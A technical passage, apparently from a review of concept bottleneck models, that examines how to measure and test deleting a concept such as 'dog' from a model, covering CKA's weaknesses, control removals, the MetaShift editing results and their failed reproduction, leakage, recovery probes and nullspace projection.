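| Concepts in the bank | Variance of the deleted score, relative to each other score | Share of total variance removed | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | equal | 12.5% | 0.935 |
| 100 | one tenth | 0.1% | 0.99995 |
| 100 | equal | 1% | 0.995 |
| 100 | four times | 3.9% | 0.928 |
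| 100 | ten times | 9.2% | 0.705 |

CKA uses the squared variances of the scores, so it depends mostly on the few scores with the largest variances and hardly at all on the rest. RSA has the same weakness. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the Pearson correlation between squared distances before and after a deletion follows the same formula as CKA for large sets of images.

If the deleted score correlates with the others, CKA is higher still. Let A be the sum of all squared variances and covariances among the remaining scores, and b the sum of the deleted score's squared covariances with each of them. Then

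CKA = (A + b) / √( A (A + 2b + v_i²) )

In the three-image example, the dog and wood scores have equal variances and a correlation of −0.5, which gives a CKA of 0.79. If they were uncorrelated, CKA would be 0.71. When the scores are correlated, deleting one changes the arrangement of the images less, because the other still captures some of the same differences between images.

Values this close to 1 are hard to compare by eye. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) spreads them out by taking the arccosine, among other transformations. A CKA of 0.995 becomes 5.7 degrees, and a CKA of 0.928 becomes 22 degrees. This makes differences easier to see but adds no information about what the head uses.

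CKA doesn't use the head's weights. Suppose 100 uncorrelated scores each have a variance of 1. The dog score's weight is 3 higher for "table" than for "sofa", and the weight of each of the other 99 scores is 0.1 higher. The difference between the two logits then has a variance of 3² + 99 · 0.1² = 9.99, of which 9 comes from the dog score. Deleting "dog" removes 90% of the variance that decides between the two classes, but CKA is still 0.995.

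An engineer can account for the weights by multiplying each score by the difference between its weights for the two classes before computing CKA. In this example, the variances become 9 for dog and 0.01 for each of the others, and CKA after the deletion is 0.01. The result then applies only to the choice between these two classes.

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, found a case where such weighting made a difference. They trained two concept bottleneck models on CLIP embeddings to tell gulls from terns. One had two concepts, white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the other added a third, a solid wing pattern. For each model, they measured how strongly the directions of the first two concepts conflicted with a fixed set of directions that a sparse autoencoder had found in the embeddings. The two models didn't differ when the researchers used ordinary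 inner products, but there was a barely significant difference (p = 0.0488) when they weighted directions by their influence on a separate classifier near its decision boundary. They trained each model from scratch, so the concept directions could move. A PCBM's concept directions are fixed, so only the weighting applies to it.

### High and low values that mislead

*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ding and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that removing a representation's lowest-variance principal components hardly changes CKA, even if classifiers fitted to the result become significantly less accurate. The formula for uncorrelated scores explains why, since principal components are uncorrelated by construction.

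CKA can also fall sharply when nothing important has changed. Davari and colleagues keep a share ρ of the points in a set of representations fixed and move the rest by a distance c in one direction. As c grows, CKA between the original and shifted sets approaches a limit proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), for ρ up to one half. They can choose the direction so that the same linear classifier separates the points with the same margin as before. Moving a single point is enough to lower CKA, and with tens of thousands of images it can bring CKA close to zero. They also built an optimisation procedure that raises or lowers CKA with little effect on a network's outputs. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute exactly the same function while the linear CKA between their representations tends to zero.

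A single outlier can also change the CKA between the scores before and after a deletion. With 1,000 images and 100 uncorrelated scores, each with a variance of 1, deleting "dog" gives a CKA of 0.995. If one image has a dog score of 100 and average scores otherwise, the variance of the dog score rises to about 11 and the CKA drops to about 0.67. Engineers should therefore plot the scores first and repeat the calculation without the most extreme images.

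Irrelevant features can raise or lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong noise to one of two otherwise identical representations lowers the CKA between them. When a concept is deleted, the irrelevant scores are the same in both versions, which raises CKA. For a bank of eight uncorrelated, equal-variance concepts, deleting one gives a CKA of 0.935. Adding 92 meaningless concepts of the same variance raises that to 0.995.

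Small samples also inflate CKA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) attributes this to the standard estimator and describes an unbiased version, for which a value near zero means no more agreement than expected by chance. The correction matters most when an engineer computes CKA separately for a small group of images, such as the few table images without dogs.

### Measurements on erased features

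The experiment closest to a before-and-after test of a PCBM is in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026). Pont and Garth erased concepts from the features of frozen networks and computed linear CKA between the original and edited features of the test examples. One dataset was Waterbirds, where the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds and the unwanted concept is the background, land or water. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background, compared with half in the test set. The backbone was a ResNet-50, a standard image network, whose 2,048 features they reduced to 128 with principal component analysis. The model had no concept layer, and they fitted a new linear classifier to the edited features after each erasure.

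Four linear erasure methods, including LEACE, left CKA at 85–86% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 56.5% to between 14% and 28%. Removing one of 128 directions with equal variance would have left CKA at 99.6%. Under the formula for uncorrelated scores, removing a principal component that holds 26% of the sum of squared variances gives a CKA of 86%. The methods don't remove exactly one such component, but the comparison suggests that the background was a prominent part of the features.

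Pont and Garth's own erasure method, which they train to preserve information about the task, changed the features more. Its CKA on Waterbirds was 62%, but worst-group accuracy rose to 71%. Choosing the method with the highest CKA would have made the classifier much worse for some birds.

Their second example of high CKA with poor accuracy is weaker. On Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, the same four methods kept CKA at about 99%, with a worst-group accuracy of 53–56%. But that accuracy was already 53% before the erasure, so the representation and the behaviour both changed little.

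RSA can diverge from behaviour in the same way. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) studied language models and computed two tables of distances between the same items, one from multiple-choice questions and one from open-ended questions. The correlation between the tables indicates how well a model represents the underlying concept regardless of format. The researchers then removed a set of attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text. Accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65.0%, while the correlation rose slightly, from 0.401 to 0.427. Removing random heads damaged the representation more. The removed heads evidently helped with the task in some way other than building this representation.

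### Control removals

A CKA of 0.93 after deleting "dog" could mean that dogs were important to the representation, or that deleting any concept from this bank has a similar effect. To find out which, the engineer has to delete other concepts and compare the CKA values.

Random directions are the most common control. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) describes a typical design for language models. For each of 472 concept-model pairs, the researchers removed the concept's direction and measured how much worse the model's internal activity separated examples with the concept from examples without it. They did the same with 10 random directions. Removing the concept direction reduced the separation 2,552 times as much as removing the median random direction.

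The ratio is large partly because random directions are an easy comparison. In a space with d dimensions, a random direction holds on average 1/d of the total variance, which is about 0.1% for an embedding of 1,024 numbers. Removing almost any direction the network uses will have a larger effect. The paper points out that the ratio varies with the width of the network, and it relies on a second statistic that does not vary with width.

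Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, tested a model related to the PCBM that scores a class by adding up one contribution per concept. When they removed the ten largest contributions for each image, the prediction changed for 16.9% of 5,000 images, compared with 1.4% when they removed ten random concepts as a control. But the bank had 4,751 concepts, of which only 190 were active in the median image, so ten random ones would include fewer than one active concept on average. Removing the ten largest contributions also lowers the class's score the most by definition. The result therefore shows that the ranking works as intended, but not that these concepts matter more than others with equally variable scores.

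A stricter control is therefore to delete other concepts whose scores have about the same variance as those for "dog". If the scores are uncorrelated, CKA depends only on their variances, so it is the same for "dog" and every control. Any difference must come from correlations with the rest of the bank. If deleting "dog" changes far more predictions than deleting the controls, the amount of variance can't be the reason. A bank of 170 concepts should contain enough matches, but a bank of eight may have none. In that case the engineer can draw random directions in the space of concept vectors and keep those whose scores vary as much as the "dog" scores.

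The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. With ten controls, "dog" would be the most extreme of the eleven one time in eleven even if it were no different from the rest. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of methods that make a trained model forget part of its data, used 100 random directions to check whether low CKA along one chosen direction was unusual. The researchers suspected that CKA might be low along any single direction, because one dimension carries so little of a representation. They also compared models they had simply retrained to see how much CKA varies between training runs. Along the chosen direction, CKA for the model before any forgetting and for two of the forgetting methods, POUR-P and POUR-D, fell below both the random-direction range and the retraining range. Deleting a concept from a PCBM doesn't require a retraining control, because the backbone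 and the concept bank stay fixed, but refitting the head or learning a new concept direction does.

The last comparison is between images with and without the concept. Suppose again that one photograph in five contains a dog and scores 1.2, and the others score zero. Deleting "dog" then lowers the squared distance by 1.44 for pairs in which exactly one image has a dog, and does not change it for other pairs. Those with exactly one dog image make up 32% of pairs, so the average over all pairs falls by 0.46. Reporting the groups separately avoids this dilution. It also tests the score, because if distances shrink between two photographs that both lack a dog, the score must be responding to something else, such as carpets. As in the earlier checks of the score, the comparison works best within one class, such as photographs of tables with and without dogs.

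This test is cleanest on pairs of inputs that differ in little except the concept. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used such sentence pairs to study negation, sentiment and entailment in the language model BERT. The researchers erased each concept with LEACE, measured how much the distance within each pair shrank, and compared this with random erasures matched for energy. They also ran 11 checks of whether an erasure affected only the intended concept, and 8 passed. In one failed check, the model had scored 96.3% before the erasure, which left no room to detect an effect. For a PCBM, an engineer could photograph the same table with the dog and then without it. The distance identity predicts how much closer the two concept vectors should move, and any remaining distance comes from the other scores.

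## Testing what removal does to predictions

An engineer deletes "dog" to change the model's answers, and similarity measures such as CKA don't show which answers changed. A successful removal changes the answers that depended on the concept and leaves the others the same. Both effects need testing, because a head that answers "table" to every photograph no longer depends on dogs but is useless. Deleting a concept that the head never used leaves all of its answers the same, so the removal has no effect.

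Yang, Huang and colleagues, in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, set a similar two-sided goal for correcting errors in image models. A correction should carry over to related failures and have as little effect as possible on unrelated examples. For the concept "dog" and the class "table", this means comparing four groups of photographs:

| Photographs | If the model uses dogs as a sign of tables | After a selective removal |
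|---|---|---|
| Tables with a dog | accuracy is inflated | accuracy falls or stays the same |
| Tables without a dog | the model misses some tables | accuracy rises or stays the same |
| Other objects with a dog | the model calls some of them tables | fewer false "table" answers |
| Other objects without a dog | little effect | little change |

A fall in accuracy in the first row isn't damage, because the model got some of those photographs right only because of the dog. The concept may also be legitimate evidence for another class, such as "kennel". Accuracy on "kennel" may well drop after "dog" is deleted entirely, but it should not drop after "dog" is pruned only for "table".

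### Accuracy by class and by group

If class k makes up a share p_k of the test images and its accuracy changes by Δ_k, average accuracy changes by

Σ_k p_k Δ_k

With five classes of equal size, a 10-point change in one class moves the average by only 2 points, and an opposite change in another class can cancel it.

Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, trained a sparse linear model, with about ten concepts per class, to recognise airplanes, beds, cars, cows and keyboards. Most beds in the training photographs came with a cat, while those in the test photographs came with a dog. Removing the concept "cat" from the class "bed" lowered average accuracy from 90.6% to 76.4%. The drop came almost entirely from beds, where accuracy fell from 78% to 0%. Accuracy on keyboards rose from 92% to 98%, and the other classes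 barely changed.

The unedited model recognised 78% of the beds in photographs without cats, so it can't have needed a cat to recognise a bed, although Bénard and colleagues conclude that it relied entirely on this shortcut. More likely, the cat score was well above zero even without a cat, perhaps because it also responds to dogs. Pruning would then have subtracted a large amount from the total for "bed" on every photograph. Replacing the score with its average over photographs of beds without cats would test this explanation, because it would keep that amount in the total.

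Accuracy by class can still hide the effect of removing a concept if only some images in the class contain it. Bénard and colleagues used Waterbirds, where models can use the background as a shortcut for classifying the bird, and tested each of the four combinations of bird type and background separately. Their model replaces each concept's weight with a curve, so the effect of a concept's score need not be proportional to its size. Without retraining, they removed either the background concepts, such as "harbor" and "tree", or the bird concepts, such as "duck-like body".

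| Concepts removed | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 58.0% | 34.9% | 89.3% | 70.4% |
| Background | 100.0% | 97.7% | 11.7% | 36.1% | 61.4% |
| Bird | 99.1% | 45.5% | 22.1% | 89.9% | 64.1% |

Removing the background raised accuracy for landbirds on water by 40 points but lowered it for waterbirds on both backgrounds, so the removal mostly made the model more likely to predict "landbird". The gain for landbirds on water is therefore not enough to show that the removal succeeded. Removing the bird concepts had a more selective effect, lowering accuracy by about 13 points for each of the two groups with misleading backgrounds, where correct predictions depend on information about the bird, and changing it by less than 1 point for the other two groups.

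The results for the linear model probably contain an error. After removing the background concepts, Bénard and colleagues report 100% accuracy for both groups of birds on their usual background and 0% for both groups on the other, and describe the model as a trivial predictor. But a model that always gives the same answer would get both groups of one kind of bird right and both groups of the other kind wrong. The reported figures are what a perfect classifier of backgrounds would produce, so two columns may have been swapped. The average can't be used to distinguish the two models because it is 50% in either case. Enouen and Galhotra also found that removal alone can lower a PCBM's worst-group accuracy.

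### The MetaShift experiment

The main evidence that editing a PCBM improves its predictions comes from Yuksekgonul and colleagues. They used MetaShift, a dataset by Weixin Liang and James Zou that sorts photographs by which objects appear together. One task used the five classes from the earlier example with tables and dogs, and the other used the five classes that Bénard and colleagues later reused for their bed example.

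In each of ten scenarios, one class's training photographs all contained a companion object, such as a dog, and its test photographs contained a different one, such as a cat. The researchers built a PCBM and a PCBM-h with Broden concepts, then set the weight of the training companion to zero for that class, with or without rescaling the class's remaining weights. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on some photographs from the test domain and tested it on others. They call this an oracle because an engineer would not normally have photographs from the test domain.

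The table gives accuracy on the shifted class. "Rescaled" means pruned and rescaled.

| Companion in training → in test | PCBM: unedited | Pruned | Rescaled | Fine-tuned | PCBM-h: unedited | Pruned | Rescaled | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed: dog → cat | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.920 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.780 | 0.900 |
| Bed: cat → dog | 0.680 | 0.700 | 0.720 | 0.940 | 0.760 | 0.740 | 0.760 | 0.940 |
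| Table: dog → cat | 0.520 | 0.540 | 0.620 | 0.760 | 0.600 | 0.620 | 0.640 | 0.780 |
| Table: cat → dog | 0.660 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.760 | 0.540 | 0.580 | 0.640 | 0.820 |
| Table: books → dog | 0.600 | 0.580 | 0.780 | 0.720 | 0.660 | 0.700 | 0.760 | 0.680 |
| Table: books → cat | 0.620 | 0.680 | 0.800 | 0.820 | 0.760 | 0.800 | 0.820 | 0.780 |
| Car: dog → cat | 0.718 | 0.718 | 0.744 | 0.949 | 0.795 | 0.769 | 0.795 | 0.974 |
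| Car: cat → dog | 0.620 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.840 | 0.640 | 0.660 | 0.740 | 0.720 |
| Cow: dog → cat | 0.778 | 0.750 | 0.778 | 0.944 | 0.639 | 0.639 | 0.639 | 0.917 |
| Keyboard: dog → cat | 0.620 | 0.580 | 0.720 | 0.940 | 0.400 | 0.460 | 0.560 | 0.940 |
| Published average | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.750 | 0.859 | 0.657 | 0.672 | 0.713 | 0.861 |

For the PCBM, pruning with rescaling achieved almost half the gain of fine-tuning on average. The PCBM-h gained less, rising from 0.657 to 0.713. Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute this to information about the companion that remains in the residual predictor.

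The effect of pruning alone is much less certain. The increments in the scores suggest that most scenarios were tested on 50 photographs, and two on 39 and 36. On that basis, the pruned PCBM classified a net 10 more photographs correctly out of 475, and 7 of those came from cars with a dog. Accuracy rose in five scenarios, fell in three and stayed the same in two, which could easily happen by chance. The ten results for the pruned PCBM also average 0.677, not the published 0.686. With rescaling, the gain was 46 photographs, and accuracy did not fall in any scenario.

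Pruning and rescaling can outperform fine-tuning. In the scenario with books in training and dogs in testing, the pruned and rescaled PCBM reached 0.780, compared with 0.720 for the fine-tuned one. One possible reason is that fine-tuning has to balance all five classes, while rescaling favours the only class scored in the test.

### Losing the concept or favouring the class

The MetaShift results cover only photographs of the shifted class, so a model that always answered "table" would score 1.000 on the table scenarios. Anything that raises the total for "table" therefore looks like an improvement, even if the model starts misclassifying stoves as tables. This matters most for rescaling, which increases all of the class's remaining weights. Rescaling accounts for about two thirds of the PCBM's gain in the published averages and almost four fifths (36 of 46 photographs) in the scenario results.

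The scenario results also weaken the explanation that the PCBM-h gained less mainly because of leftover information in its residual predictor. If that were so, pruning should help the PCBM-h less than the PCBM, but it gained almost as many photographs for the PCBM-h (9) as for the PCBM (10). The difference comes from rescaling, which added 20 photographs for the PCBM-h and 36 for the PCBM. If the two models share the same concept weights, editing the concept head changes a photograph's totals by the same amount in both. The residual predictor may have widened the gaps between the totals, so the same boost changed fewer answers.

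Pruning also changes the class's total directly. For a photograph of a table without a dog, pruning a positive dog weight helps only if the dog score is negative, because the negative score had lowered the total for "table". An engineer can therefore check the sign of the score to see in advance which photographs pruning might correct.

A simple control for favouritism is to add a constant δ to the class's total in the unedited model. Let R(δ) be the share of tables that the model then recognises and F(δ) the share of other photographs that it calls tables. Both rise as δ grows. If the edited model has the shares R_e and F_e, the engineer chooses δ* so that F(δ*) = F_e. The gain then splits into two parts:

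R_e − R(0) = [R(δ*) − R(0)] + [R_e − R(δ*)]

The first part is what the model would have gained by answering "table" more readily. The second is what it gained by getting better at telling tables from other objects.

Suppose the unedited model recognises 26 of 50 tables and wrongly calls 4 of 200 other photographs tables. After pruning and rescaling, it recognises 31 tables and makes 10 such errors. If the unedited model with a suitable constant δ also makes 10 errors and recognises 30 tables, then four of the five extra tables come from favouring the class, and only one comes from better distinguishing tables from other objects. The engineer should choose δ on a separate set of labelled photographs, because tuning it on the test set gives the control an unfair advantage.

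Even the second part may not come from removing "dog", since rescaling also changes the balance between the class's remaining weights and its constant. Two more controls can test this. One is to rescale the weights without pruning, as in the earlier example with wood and legs. The other is to prune a different concept that has the same weight for the class and contributes about as much to its total, then rescale as before. If pruning "dog" improves the distinction more than both controls do, the improvement is due to removing "dog" itself. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran none of these controls on the ten scenarios.

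### The user study

In the MetaShift experiment, Yuksekgonul and colleagues knew which concept was spurious. They then tested whether people could find harmful concepts without being told which ones they were. They recruited 30 volunteers, mainly machine learning practitioners and researchers, and gave each nine scenarios with a shifted class. One model had learned keyboards only from photographs that also contained a cat, another had learned cars in snow, and a third televisions next to fireplaces. The models used CLIP's image encoder as the backbone and text directions from ConceptNet as concepts.

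Participants saw the five class names and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the shifted class. They had to remove concepts that might prevent the model from generalising, such as those that seemed unrelated to the class. They learned the accuracy before and after their edits only at the end. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts per scenario in 34.3 seconds.

The researchers compared these choices with random and greedy pruning, which removed the same number of concepts from the same ten. Greedy pruning repeatedly removed the concept whose removal most improved test accuracy, so it needed labelled test photographs.

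| Accuracy on the shifted class | Unedited | Random | Users | Greedy | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 0.620 | 0.604 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.824 |
| PCBM-h | 0.642 | 0.622 | 0.736 | 0.766 | 0.856 |

Each of the 30 participants improved the model on average over the nine scenarios, and 8 improved it in every scenario. The PCBM's accuracy rose from 0.520 to 0.787 on keyboards, which accounts for 30% of the total gain, but only from 0.580 to 0.607 on paintings.

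Random pruning is a useful control because it shows that removing an arbitrary three or four influential concepts doesn't help. It matches the number of concepts users removed but not the size of their weights, so it doesn't rule out that users chose concepts with smaller or larger effects. The control would also be stronger if it excluded concepts that obviously define the class. Removing "keys" from a keyboard detector is likely to make it worse, and users can beat random choice just by avoiding such mistakes.

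Yuksekgonul and colleagues also published accuracy over all five classes for this study. The PCBM's overall accuracy rose by 0.019, from 0.803 to 0.822. With classes of equal size, the gain of 0.099 on the shifted class alone would raise overall accuracy by 0.020, so the other four classes lost almost no accuracy on average. This is much better evidence of a selective edit than the MetaShift experiment provides, although small losses and gains in individual classes may have cancelled out. The test also left out keyboards with a cat, so it doesn't show how the edit affected them.

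The PCBM-h gained 0.094, almost as much as the PCBM, even though its residual predictor still had access to the whole embedding. This is probably because the residual predictor added little. Before editing, the two models had identical accuracy on the shifted class in the first three scenarios listed (0.720, 0.520 and 0.700). Across all nine scenarios, the mean absolute difference between them was less than 3 percentage points, compared with more than 9 points in the MetaShift experiment.

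The CLIP concepts had apparently captured most of the information the classifier needed, so the same change to the concept weights changed the predictions for mostly the same photographs in both models. Editing the concept head may achieve less if the residual predictor contributes more to the decision or has learned the companion object itself, so the result doesn't show that a residual predictor is harmless in general.

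### The 2024 reproduction

Midavaine and colleagues confirmed that PCBMs largely preserve accuracy and don't need labelled concept datasets, but they could not adequately reproduce the claim about global editing. In their MetaShift experiment, pruning produced a gain of only 0.0002, or one more correct answer in 5,000. Bénard and colleagues later pruned linear models in six of the ten original scenarios and found a clear loss.

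| Study | Photographs scored | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | shifted class | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.750 |
| Midavaine and colleagues | probably all five classes | 0.8637 | 0.8639 | 0.8638 |
| Bénard and colleagues, linear model | all five classes | 0.850 | 0.781 | not tested |

Midavaine and colleagues don't specify in their presentation which classes the accuracy covers. Their starting value of 0.8637 is close to the overall accuracy of Bénard and colleagues and far above the original result for the shifted class. A different backbone may also have contributed to the difference. The original paper's main text describes the backbone as a ResNet-50 variant trained on ImageNet, but the editing instructions in *Reproducing Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, the code repository of Midavaine and colleagues (2024), specify CLIP's ResNet-50.

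Scoring all five classes would reduce the original improvement of 0.094 on one class to 0.019 overall if the other four stayed the same, but would not erase it. Two explanations remain. Rescaling may have reduced accuracy on the other classes enough to cancel the gain on the shifted class, or the model may have put so little weight on the companion object that neither edit had any effect. Counting the individual predictions that changed would distinguish between them, because the first explanation implies many changes that cancel out and the second implies almost none.

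The user study failed more clearly. In Midavaine and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell from 0.822 to 0.733 after users pruned the model, to 0.741 after random pruning and to 0.747 after greedy pruning. Users spent about as long on each scenario as in the original study, 36.6 seconds. Poor choices by the participants can't fully explain the drop, because greedy pruning, which selects concepts by their effect on accuracy, also made the model worse.

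The sign of the scores may explain the difference. Bénard and colleagues note that the cosine between CLIP's image and text embeddings typically lies between 0.1 and 0.3. If every score is positive, pruning a positive weight lowers the class's total on every photograph. Without rescaling, pruning can't correct any errors on the shifted class or lower accuracy on the other classes, whichever concepts someone picks. If the 0.822 covers five classes of equal size, the users' edits must therefore have lowered accuracy on the shifted class by at least 5 × 0.089, or about 45 percentage points.

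In the original study, by contrast, even random pruning raised the PCBM's accuracy on the shifted class in four of the nine scenarios. Pruning alone could not do this if all the scores were positive. Yuksekgonul and colleagues mention only pruning in describing the user study, but they may also have rescaled the weights or used scores that can be negative. If Midavaine and colleagues did neither, the two studies tested different edits. This is an inference from the published numbers, and someone would have to rerun the study both ways to confirm it.

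The original paper describes its setup in ways that allow for such differences. Its general training details give 50 training photographs per class and a penalty strength of 0.002 for MetaShift, while its section on the editing experiment gives 100 photographs and a strength of 0.05. That section also names ResNet-18 as the backbone, while the main text names a larger ResNet-50 variant. Midavaine and colleagues list missing details and code among the problems they met. Their editing script runs six scenarios with one random seed. European data protection law prevented them from publishing the dataset from their user study, so outsiders can't apply the participants' choices with rescaling.

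Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the original team, have replied only in a note on the page for their code. They call the reproduction "very detailed" and recommend it to readers. They don't dispute the result on editing or explain it.

The rerun by Bénard and colleagues makes the original gain from pruning look fragile. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had found improvements in four of the same six scenarios, but in the rerun the linear model improved in none. Its accuracy stayed the same in one scenario and fell by up to 0.144 in the others. For beds with a cat in training and a dog in testing, pruning raised accuracy on the shifted class from 0.680 to 0.700 in the original experiment but lowered it from 0.78 to zero in the rerun. The rerun allowed only about ten concepts per class, so each concept probably influenced the prediction more, and the concept scores were probably never negative. Bénard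 and colleagues did not rescale the remaining weights, so their result is evidence against pruning alone and doesn't show whether the larger gain from rescaling would hold up.

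## Finding what survives deletion and erasing it from the image features

Deleting "dog" stops the dog score from affecting predictions, but a dog in the photograph can still affect them. The backbone still represents the animal, and the head may respond to it through the scores of other concepts, as can the residual predictor in a PCBM-h through the embedding. To prevent all of these effects, an engineer has to edit the embedding itself, which may also remove information the model needs.

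### Overlapping concept directions

In a two-dimensional example, "dog" has the direction (1, 0) and "fur" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, so each score is the inner product of the embedding with the direction. The embedding (2, 0), which points along "dog", has a dog score of 2 and a fur score of 0.6 · 2 = 1.2. Deleting "dog" leaves the fur score at 1.2, all of which comes from the dog part of the embedding. If "table" has a weight of 0.5 for fur, the dog part still adds 0.6 to the total for "table".

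Over many images, fur alone is an imperfect substitute for dog. If the two numbers vary independently and by the same amount, the scores have a correlation of 0.6, so the fur score explains 36% of the variance of the dog score. A third concept can supply the rest. With "tail" in the direction (0, 1), the dog direction is a combination of the other two, and the same combination gives the dog score of every image:

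dog = (5 · fur − 4 · tail) / 3

For the embedding (2, 0), the fur score is 1.2 and the tail score is 0, which gives 6/3 = 2. In general, if the deleted direction lies in the span of the others, so that c_i = Σ_{j≠i} β_j c_j, taking the inner product of both sides with f(x) gives

s_i = Σ_{j≠i} β_j (‖c_j‖² / ‖c_i‖²) s_j

If c_i lies in the span of the other concept vectors, a refitted head could rebuild the deleted score exactly, as with the redundant scores in the label-free ImageNet model. In a smaller bank, part of c_i usually lies outside that span. A linear head can't compute that part's contribution exactly from the other scores, but it may still estimate it well if the contribution varies little between real images or correlates with the other scores.

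The existing head doesn't rebuild anything, because its weights stay the same. To find out how strongly it still responds to dogs, let u be the dog direction scaled to length 1. Moving an embedding one unit along u changes the total for class k by

Σ_{j≠i} w_kj ⟨c_j, u⟩ / ‖c_j‖²

In the example, this is 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.3. An engineer can calculate it from the weights and the concept bank, without any images. It can be zero even when the dog score is fully recoverable, so a deletion that works today may fail after someone refits the head.

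### Leakage

A score can also contain information unrelated to its concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace this leakage to the models' training, which requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't stop the score from encoding other information.

One test for leakage leaves a known property of the images, such as floor colour, out of the concept list. A small network predicts this property from the true concept labels, and a second predicts it from both the labels and the model's concept scores. Leakage is the second network's advantage over the first, as a share of the total uncertainty about the property. The first network is needed as a baseline because, if the property correlates with the concepts, even perfect scores would help predict it.

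They compared an ordinary network, a standard CBM and their own "minimal" CBM, which has a penalty that pulls each score towards a value determined only by its concept. The table shows the minimal CBM with the strongest penalty. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain pictures of simple objects, and the task is to name the object's shape.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary network | Leakage, CBM | Leakage, minimal CBM | Accuracy, CBM | Accuracy, minimal CBM |
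|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On Shapes3D, the standard CBM classified every shape correctly although its concepts contain little information about shape, so most of its accuracy came from leakage. Its concept scores also contained information about properties that are useless for the task, such as scene orientation, where leakage was 20.6%.

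The measure detects leakage only of the properties researchers test for. With the weakest penalty, measured leakage on Shapes3D was 2.5%, yet accuracy was 100%. The scores were probably still leaking the shape itself, while the test measured leakage of the floor and wall colours.

These models learned their scores and their task together, which rewards leakage. A PCBM fixes its concept directions before it learns the task, so its training doesn't reward leakage in this way. Its scores can still contain extra information if the example images were badly chosen or if the backbone represents two things along similar directions. Deleting "dog" then leaves any information about dogs that is in the fur score, and also removes any information about carpets that is in the dog score.

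### The residual predictor

Deleting a score doesn't change the output of a PCBM-h's residual predictor. For class k, the predictor's response to the dog direction is ⟨w_{r,k}, u⟩, which adds to the response of the remaining concepts. If the predictor's weights for "table" are (0.4, 0.1), the embedding (2, 0) gets 0.8 from the predictor and 0.6 from fur, so the dog still adds 1.4 to the model's output for "table" after the deletion.

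This calculation is only as reliable as the direction u, so the difference of means is a better choice here than an SVM's direction. If the response is close to zero for every class, the residual predictor is unlikely to be the cause of an edit's disappointing effect, such as PCBM-h's smaller gains from pruning with rescaling.

### Testing what remains with a probe

A recovery probe is a classifier trained to predict the deleted concept from what remains in the model. The engineer labels a set of task images for "dog", computes their concept vectors without the dog score, trains the probe on some of the images and tests it on the rest. For a PCBM-h, the probe should also receive the outputs of the residual predictor, one per class. Giving it the whole embedding would be pointless, because it could predict "dog" from the embedding as easily as before the deletion.

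A common measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random image with a dog a higher value than a random image without one. Guessing gives 0.5. Comparing the probe's AUROC with that of the same probe trained on the full concept vector shows how much the deletion removed.

A high AUROC doesn't prove that the model has kept information about dogs. Suppose 80% of the photographs with dogs show a table, and 20% of those without dogs do. Someone who knows only the class and guesses "dog" for every table reaches an AUROC of 0.8. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, call this imputation, and give its general value as

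½ + ½ |P(table | dog) − P(table | no dog)|

A probe that reaches an AUROC of 0.8 may therefore only be recognising tables, which the classifier is meant to do. He and colleagues reserve "conditional leakage" for information about the concept that remains among images of the same class. The engineer should test for it by measuring the probe's AUROC separately on tables and other objects.

Even within a class, a probe can detect information that the head does not use. If the probe succeeds but the head's calculated response to dogs is near zero, the deletion has probably worked for the current head. The linear response can miss some effects, so it is still worth comparing predictions for the same table with and without a dog.

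### Projecting out one or more directions

Projecting out "dog" means subtracting the part of the embedding that lies along the "dog" direction. This turns (2, 0) into (0, 0), so the fur score falls from 1.2 to 0 and the residual predictor's input no longer has a "dog" component.

The same edit harms other images. A photograph of a furry cat might have the embedding (1.2, 1.6), which is two units along the "fur" direction. Its fur score is 2, and its dog score is 1.2 because the two directions overlap. Erasing "dog" changes the embedding to (0, 1.6) and lowers the fur score to 1.28. This 36% loss equals the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. Researchers call such losses collateral damage.

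A single projection can also remove too little. As *Null It Out* (2020) explains, a concept often affects several directions, so a new classifier can still find it after an engineer projects out the direction used by the first. Its method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats the procedure. It trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects the embeddings onto the space that this classifier ignores, and trains another classifier on the result. The final edit is the product of all the projections:

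P = P_m · … · P_1 · P_0

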